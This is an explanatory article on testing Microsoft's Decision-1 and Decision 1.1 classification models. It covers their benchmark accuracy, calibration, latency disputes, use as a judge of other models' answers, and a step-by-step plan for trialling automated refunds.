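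The content may also lack the facts needed to answer the question. "I was charged twice" shows that the customer believes there were two charges. To decide whether a refund is due, the software has to add the payment record to the request. Without that record, even a high probability is based only on how the message is worded.

Decision models are unsuited to some questions. According to Botmonster Tech, TypeSafe warns in its documentation that Jev can't count, compare dates or do arithmetic. It is safest to assume the same of Decision 1.1 until tests show otherwise. Ordinary code can check without error whether two charges have the same amount and date, and the model can then judge what the customer wants.

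Открытые системы's *Microsoft освобождает генеративный ИИ от бремени принятия двоичных решений* (2026) reports that Microsoft describes Decision-1 as potentially sensitive to how the question and criteria are phrased. A developer can test this by writing the question in three ways and running the same 100 messages through each version. If many answers change, the descriptions are probably too vague.

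Microsoft optimised Decision-1 for English and evaluated it in more than 20 other languages, but Nopanen notes that Finnish and Swedish were not among them. A threshold that works for English messages may be too low for Finnish ones, so the model needs separate testing in each language it will handle.

The model returns no reasons for its decisions, so the company should save the content, the exact question, the options, the probabilities and the model version for each important one. If a decision turns out to be wrong, a developer can then rerun the request with one thing changed at a time, such as the description of an option, and see what changes the answer. A person still has to supply the reason for any decision that the company must justify to a customer, such as refusing a refund.

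## Testing the decision model's accuracy, confidence and speed

In Microsoft's own evaluation, Decision 1.1 chose the right answer 78.8% of the time on average. Microsoft tested the model on 102 benchmarks with more than 385,000 questions, all kept out of its training. Microsoft reports that the model led in seven of nine categories of ability, which means at least one rival matched or beat it in the other two. Microsoft's summary doesn't name those two categories or give the rivals' scores. Buyers may want to ask for both, because a company that wants to sort documents gains little from a model's lead in choosing tools.

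### Two averages that don't compare

Microsoft's October model, Decision-1, averaged 83.5% in its launch test, which used 36 benchmarks and 147,137 questions. That doesn't make it better than Decision 1.1, because the newer model faced a different set of questions. If Decision 1.1 also scored 83.5% on the original 36 benchmarks, an average of 76.2% on 66 harder ones would be enough to produce the lower figure:

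(36 × 83.5 + 66 × 76.2) / 102 = 78.8

This assumes that Microsoft kept the old benchmarks and weighted them equally. Microsoft says Decision 1.1 is the more accurate of the two, which is believable, but measuring the improvement would require running both models on the same questions.

The October test is more informative about rivals. 박 lists seven: Jev, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna with its Decisions API, and five models with open weights. Jev scored 82.3%, the closest of the rivals whose scores 박 gives. The test has so many questions that Microsoft's lead of 1.2 points is unlikely to come from luck on individual questions. But Microsoft chose the benchmarks, and a different set of 36 could have put Jev ahead.

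An outside test did put Jev ahead of Decision-1. JevBench is a benchmark for decision models from Benchmark Heaven, a site that compares AI models. On 10 October, the benchmark ranked Decision-1 seventh of 14 models that were about as cheap and fast as Jev. Decision-1 scored 70.8 for capability, compared with 73.5 for OpenAI's Decisions API and 77.1 for Jev.

JevBench is much smaller than Microsoft's test. Its September edition had 534 decisions, according to Benchmark Heaven's *Jev-class models* (2026). In a test of that size, chance could easily produce the 2.7-point gap between Decision-1 and OpenAI's service, but it is a less likely explanation for the 6.3-point gap between Decision-1 and Jev. The safest reading of the two tests is that Decision-1 and Jev were close, and that which came first depended on the choice of questions.

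Zinner (2026), in *When to Use Jev (and Other Decision Models)*, tested whether Decision-1 recognises when none of the options is right. Decision-1 and three other models all chose "none of these" every time the correct answer was missing. Zinner then offered separate options for "the answer is missing" and "there isn't enough information". Decision-1 got all 12 cases of each kind right, while Perplexity's model identified 9 of the 12 cases with a missing answer and Cloudflare's Clef only 4. With only 12 cases of each kind, a model that is right 80% of the time would still get all 12 of one kind right about once in 15 attempts. Still, the result is encouraging for anyone who adds "other" and "cannot tell" to a list of options.

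### What an average hides

One wrong choice can spoil a whole chain of decisions. If each of five independent decisions had a 78.8% chance of being right, all five would be right only 30% of the time:

0.788⁵ = 0.30

To get all five right 95% of the time, the model would need to be right on 99% of single decisions.

Real errors aren't always independent. One confusing message might cause three mistakes while the next ten cause none, which would make the share of perfect runs higher than this formula predicts. A measured example comes from one test in the Decision Index (Artificial Analysis, 2026), a group of tests for decision models. The test uses 1,500 private documents, such as résumés, receipts and invoices. For each document, a model makes five decisions and extracts ten facts, and it passes only if all 15 answers are right.

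Drex Max v1.1, a decision model from Nace AI, got 97% of the answers right but passed only 63% of the documents. With 15 answers per document, independent errors would give almost exactly that result, since 0.97¹⁵ is about 63%. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, a text model, got 99% of the answers right and passed 92% of the documents. The two models therefore differed by two percentage points on answers and 29 on documents.

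Drex did worse on decisions than on facts. It made all five decisions correctly on 71% of the documents, which corresponds to about 93% accuracy per decision.

Routine work may be much easier than a benchmark. In September's JevBench, Jev answered all of the easy questions correctly, 99% of the standard ones and 74% of the hard ones. Sending "I was charged twice" to the billing team is probably closer to the easy questions. A benchmark score depends partly on how many hard questions the author includes, so a model that scores 78.8% could still route simple messages almost perfectly and do poorly on ambiguous ones.

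If the software passes uncertain answers to a person, the accuracy that matters is that of the answers it keeps, which depends on the quality of the model's probabilities.

### Measuring calibration

To check calibration, a tester groups answers by their stated probability and counts how many in each group are right. Here are three possible results for 100 answers that a model gave at 90%:

| Right answers | Gap | Result |
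|---|---|---|
| 96 | 6 points | Underconfident |
| 90 | 0 points | Well calibrated |
| 84 | 6 points | Overconfident |

The second row shows the average result for a well-calibrated model, but such a model would still get 84 or fewer right in about one of every 25 tests like this. A small gap in a small group is therefore weak evidence of a problem.

The *calibration error* is the average gap over all the groups, weighted by the number of answers in each. Say the model also gave 300 answers at 98%, of which 288, or 96%, were right. That group has a gap of 2 points. Together with the overconfident group in the table, it gives:

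(100 × 6 + 300 × 2) / 400 = 3 points

According to 박, Decision-1 ranked first for accuracy in Microsoft's October test but third for calibration, with a score of 92.2. If that score is 100 minus the calibration error, the model's probabilities were off by an average of 7.8 points, but Microsoft may have used another formula. With an error of that size, refund decisions made with a stated 95% confidence might be right only 87% of the time.

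Microsoft reports better calibration for Decision 1.1, but its summary of the evaluation gives no figure.

A low calibration error isn't enough by itself. Imagine a model that is right 79% of the time and gives every answer a probability of 79%. It has a calibration error of zero, but its probabilities are useless for deciding which answers to review. Artificial Analysis therefore uses a score that rewards both accuracy and well-placed confidence. For each question, *p* is the probability of the chosen answer, and *c* is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

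score = 50 × (1 + *c* − (*p* − *c*)²)

| Answer | Stated probability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 90% | 99.5 |
| Right | 60% | 92 |
| Wrong | 60% | 32 |
| Wrong | 90% | 9.5 |

A confident answer scores 7.5 points more than a hesitant one if it is right and 22.5 points less if it is wrong. A model scores highest on average when its stated confidence matches its true chance of being right.

On the document test, Clef passed 36% of documents and a rival, Celeris-1.1 Decision, passed 24%, but the two had the same score because Clef was much more confident when it was wrong. A company that acts on every answer would prefer Clef, while one that reviews the doubtful cases might do just as well with Celeris.

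Artificial Analysis includes Microsoft in version 2.1 of the index, so its leaderboard is a good place to look for an outside result, as long as the buyer checks which of Microsoft's two decision models it lists.

### The dispute over speed

Microsoft reported a median latency of 85 milliseconds for Decision-1, meaning half of the requests finished within that time. Srivastava described it as the fastest model in the comparison, 4.5 times faster than the second-fastest model, Quyet-1.0-Large, and 35 times faster than OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol.

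H2O.ai, which makes one of the open models in the comparison, objected to how Microsoft had compared locally hosted models. When a company runs an open model on its own machines, the model's speed depends on the chips, the serving software and the number of requests it handles at once. Microsoft amended its launch post after publication, but the editor's note that 박 describes concerns the addition of Jev to the accuracy and calibration comparisons, so it doesn't settle the argument about speed.

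JevBench measured 459 milliseconds for Decision-1 through Azure, Microsoft's cloud, more than five times Microsoft's figure. Both numbers can be right, because a request to a cloud model has several parts:

1. The request travels from the customer's computer to the data centre. If the program has to open a new connection first, messages go back and forth several times before the model receives anything.
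2. The cloud service checks the login and sends the request to a machine that runs the model.
3. The request may wait behind others.
4. The model processes the input and scores the options.
5. The answer travels back.

Timing on the model's own server measures only the fourth part. JevBench's timing includes all five because, according to Benchmark Heaven, it sends requests one at a time from a server in Germany. Microsoft's 85 milliseconds could be the model's own time or the time for a complete request from a nearby computer.

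Location and test design can make a large difference to measured speed. JevBench measured 650 milliseconds for Jev 1.13.0 in September, while Artificial Analysis measured 92 milliseconds for Jev 1.14 in November. The newer version may be faster, but a difference between the two test set-ups is a more likely explanation than a sevenfold improvement in two months.

Locally hosted models have an advantage in JevBench's speed measurements because their requests don't travel to a distant data centre or compete with other customers' requests. To compensate, JevBench doubles their measured times and adds a further 0.15 seconds for models on its own servers. A model on those servers that answers in 155 milliseconds would therefore appear at 460, level with Decision-1. The site calls this adjustment "an assumption, not a measurement". It is a reasonable way to approximate a busy service, but a company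 that runs an open model on its own lightly used server could see much shorter times.

Fixed delays also shrink the ratio between two models' response times. Microsoft's figures imply that GPT-6 Sol takes about three seconds per decision. If travel and handling added 0.37 seconds to both models, Sol would take 3.35 seconds and Decision-1 would take 0.46, so Decision-1's speed advantage would fall from 35-fold to about sevenfold. The customer would still save almost three seconds per decision.

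The same arithmetic applies to Microsoft's claim that Decision 1.1 is more than twice as fast as Decision-1. If the model's own processing took 85 of JevBench's 459 milliseconds, halving that time would cut the total to about 417 milliseconds, a saving of 9%. A customer whose software runs in the same data centre as the model would see a much larger percentage saving. An independent test timing both versions from one place would show which case is more typical.

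A slower model can be worth using when no caller is waiting for an answer. On Artificial Analysis' index, GPT-6 Luna at its top setting scored about three points higher than Drex Max v1.1 but took 11.3 seconds per task instead of 0.28. The extra seconds hardly matter for a queue of documents due by morning.

Choosing a faster tool can also save far more time than using a faster decision model. When Microsoft had a decision model choose among the three Work IQ tools, the median time to an answer was 5.6 seconds, compared with 22.3 seconds when always using "ask". Routing was faster on 12 of the 13 questions. Nearly all of the saving came from avoiding a slow tool, so a decision model that took half a second longer would have saved almost as much time. Thirteen questions are too few to show how often the model picks the wrong tool.

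### Decision-1 as a judge

Microsoft's most detailed study of Decision-1 tested it as a judge of other models' answers. Kim and Qardahji ran Decision-1 and 12 text models on the same checks, in which each response was already labeled as good or not.

Decision-1 took a median of 0.59 seconds per check, while the text models took between 2.1 and 9.0 seconds. Decision-1 was therefore 3.6 to 15 times as fast, well short of the 35-fold lead in the launch post. Kim and Qardahji timed only 60 checks per judge and call the ratios rough. Decision-1 cost $0.12 per 1,000 checks, and the text models cost between $0.70 and $34.39. At Microsoft's price, Decision-1's cost implies almost 2,900 input tokens per check, about three times JevBench's average. The longer inputs may help explain why this median time is longer than the other two.

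Accuracy depended on the threshold for a pass:

| Threshold | Bad responses caught | Good responses passed |
|---|---|---|
| 75% (default) | 78% | 70% |
| 50% | 69% | 79% |

At its default setting, Decision-1 caught more bad responses than 10 of the 12 text models, partly because it was strict. The comparison is fairer at 50%, where it passed about as many good responses as GPT-6.1 Sol and three other OpenAI models. At that setting, Decision-1, which is cheaper, caught 69% of the bad responses, while those four models caught 75% to 78%.

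The share of bad responses in real use also affects how reliable a failing verdict is. If an agent gives 1,000 responses and 100 are bad, a judge using the default threshold would fail 78 of the bad ones and 270 good ones. Only 22% of the responses it failed would actually be bad. A developer could use such a judge to choose which responses a person should read, but shouldn't report the share it fails as the agent's error rate.

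Decision-1's accuracy was close to chance near the 75% threshold. It correctly judged 51% of the 241 checks with a probability within 15 points of that threshold, compared with 74% of the rest. Reviewing those 241 by hand would remove many mistakes, but about a quarter of the other verdicts would still be wrong.

Decision-1 was more consistent than the older text models in the study. When Kim and Qardahji ran 942 checks twice, Decision-1 changed its verdict on 17, GPT-5.5 on 33 and GPT-4.1 on 43. They didn't repeat the checks with newer text models. Consistency helps developers tell whether a change to an agent improved it, because fewer verdicts change by chance. But a consistent model can still make the same mistake every time.

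### Rules, a decision model and a text model

In a smaller study, Microsoft tested whether a company needs a model at all. It compared how a fixed formula, Decision-1 and GPT-4o (a text model OpenAI released in 2024) chose a sales representative's next move, using fictional accounts but real responses from the models.

The first scenario had four accounts:

- **Apex** could bring in $76,000 and had asked to see a product feature that already existed.
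- **Summit** could bring in $210,000 but wanted features that the seller might not have.
- **Coastal** could bring in $158,000 but had asked for no contact until 23 October.
- **A building-permit applicant** had a $3.1 million construction project and a name similar to an existing customer's, but nobody had confirmed that they were the same company.

Ordinary code enforced the strictest limits before any method ranked the accounts. It blocked contact with Coastal and sent the permit applicant to a person for an identity check, so no model could override a customer's request because a deal was large enough.

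The formula used the size of the deal, the sales target, whether the customer had asked for a meeting, and whether the product had the necessary features. In this scenario all three methods gave the same ranking and the same next steps. The formula was the best choice because it cost nothing to run and anyone could see how it worked.

In the second scenario, Apex now had the larger possible deal, but its meeting was exploratory and it had no approved budget. Summit had a smaller, funded trial project and was nearly ready to start. Both had asked for a meeting, and the formula treated the two requests as equal and put Apex first. Decision-1 and GPT-4o put Summit first.

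In an earlier run, the two models differed on what to do about Apex. GPT-4o suggested contacting the company, while Decision-1 suggested more research.

The study shows that a model can use context that a simple formula leaves out, but the author wrote the accounts with "Summit first" as the intended answer, so the result isn't evidence that the model would increase sales. A developer could add "approved budget" to the formula and might get the same ranking. A model becomes more useful when the important details appear in emails and notes in too many forms to list in advance. Decision-1 and GPT-4o produced the same ranking, so the study gives no sign that writing out the reasons would have improved it, though a salesperson might still want to read them.

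### A test on a company's own cases

The subscription company from the double-charge example could test Decision 1.1 on its own refund requests before letting it issue refunds. Running 600 requests of 500 tokens each costs little more than a cent. Nearly all of the expense is the time people spend deciding the right answer to each request.

1. **Collect 600 past requests at random.** They should include the unclear ones, in roughly the proportion in which they arrive, along with the payment records that the model would see.
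2. **Have two people label each request separately.** If they agree on only 92%, some of the questions are ambiguous, and the company should clarify its refund policy before it blames a model. A third person can settle the disagreements.
3. **Split the requests into two groups.** Use 350 to improve the wording and choose a threshold, and keep 250 for the final test. Anyone who adjusts the threshold on the final group will get a result that looks better than real use.
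4. **Include a simple rule and a rival.** A rule that checks for two identical charges on the same day may solve most cases. Jev is an easy rival to add, and a text model shows whether a slower answer would be more accurate.
5. **Choose the threshold from the results.** Saha (2026), in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, warns against using 50% without checking that it suits the task. Zinner found an extreme case in which Cloudflare's Clef Flash ranked questions with enough information above those without, but gave all 120 of the answerable ones less than 50%. The preset threshold would have rejected every one of them.
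6. **Change the wording and the order of the options.** In September's JevBench, one small open model scored 72% on a group of yes-or-no questions and 21% when "no" came before "yes". Artificial Analysis found that Drex Max v1.1 kept the same answer on 91% of questions across such changes, and Clef on only 67%.
7. **Time the requests from the company's own server.** Send some one at a time and some at the rate of a busy hour, keep the connection open between them, and record both the median and the P95.

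The most important measure is the error rate among refunds the software would pay by itself. At the earlier costs of $1 for a review and $20 for a wrong refund, it has to stay below 5%. If 200 of the 250 final requests are above the threshold and 4 of those are wrong, the measured error rate is 2%. The true rate could plausibly be from about 0.5% to 5%, so this result is just enough to justify a cautious start.

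The company could begin by paying only small refunds automatically and having a person check a random tenth of them. After 2,000 automatic refunds, those checks would add another 200 labelled cases, this time from current customers. If Microsoft releases a new version, the company can rerun the original 600 requests on it before switching and compare the two versions case by case.
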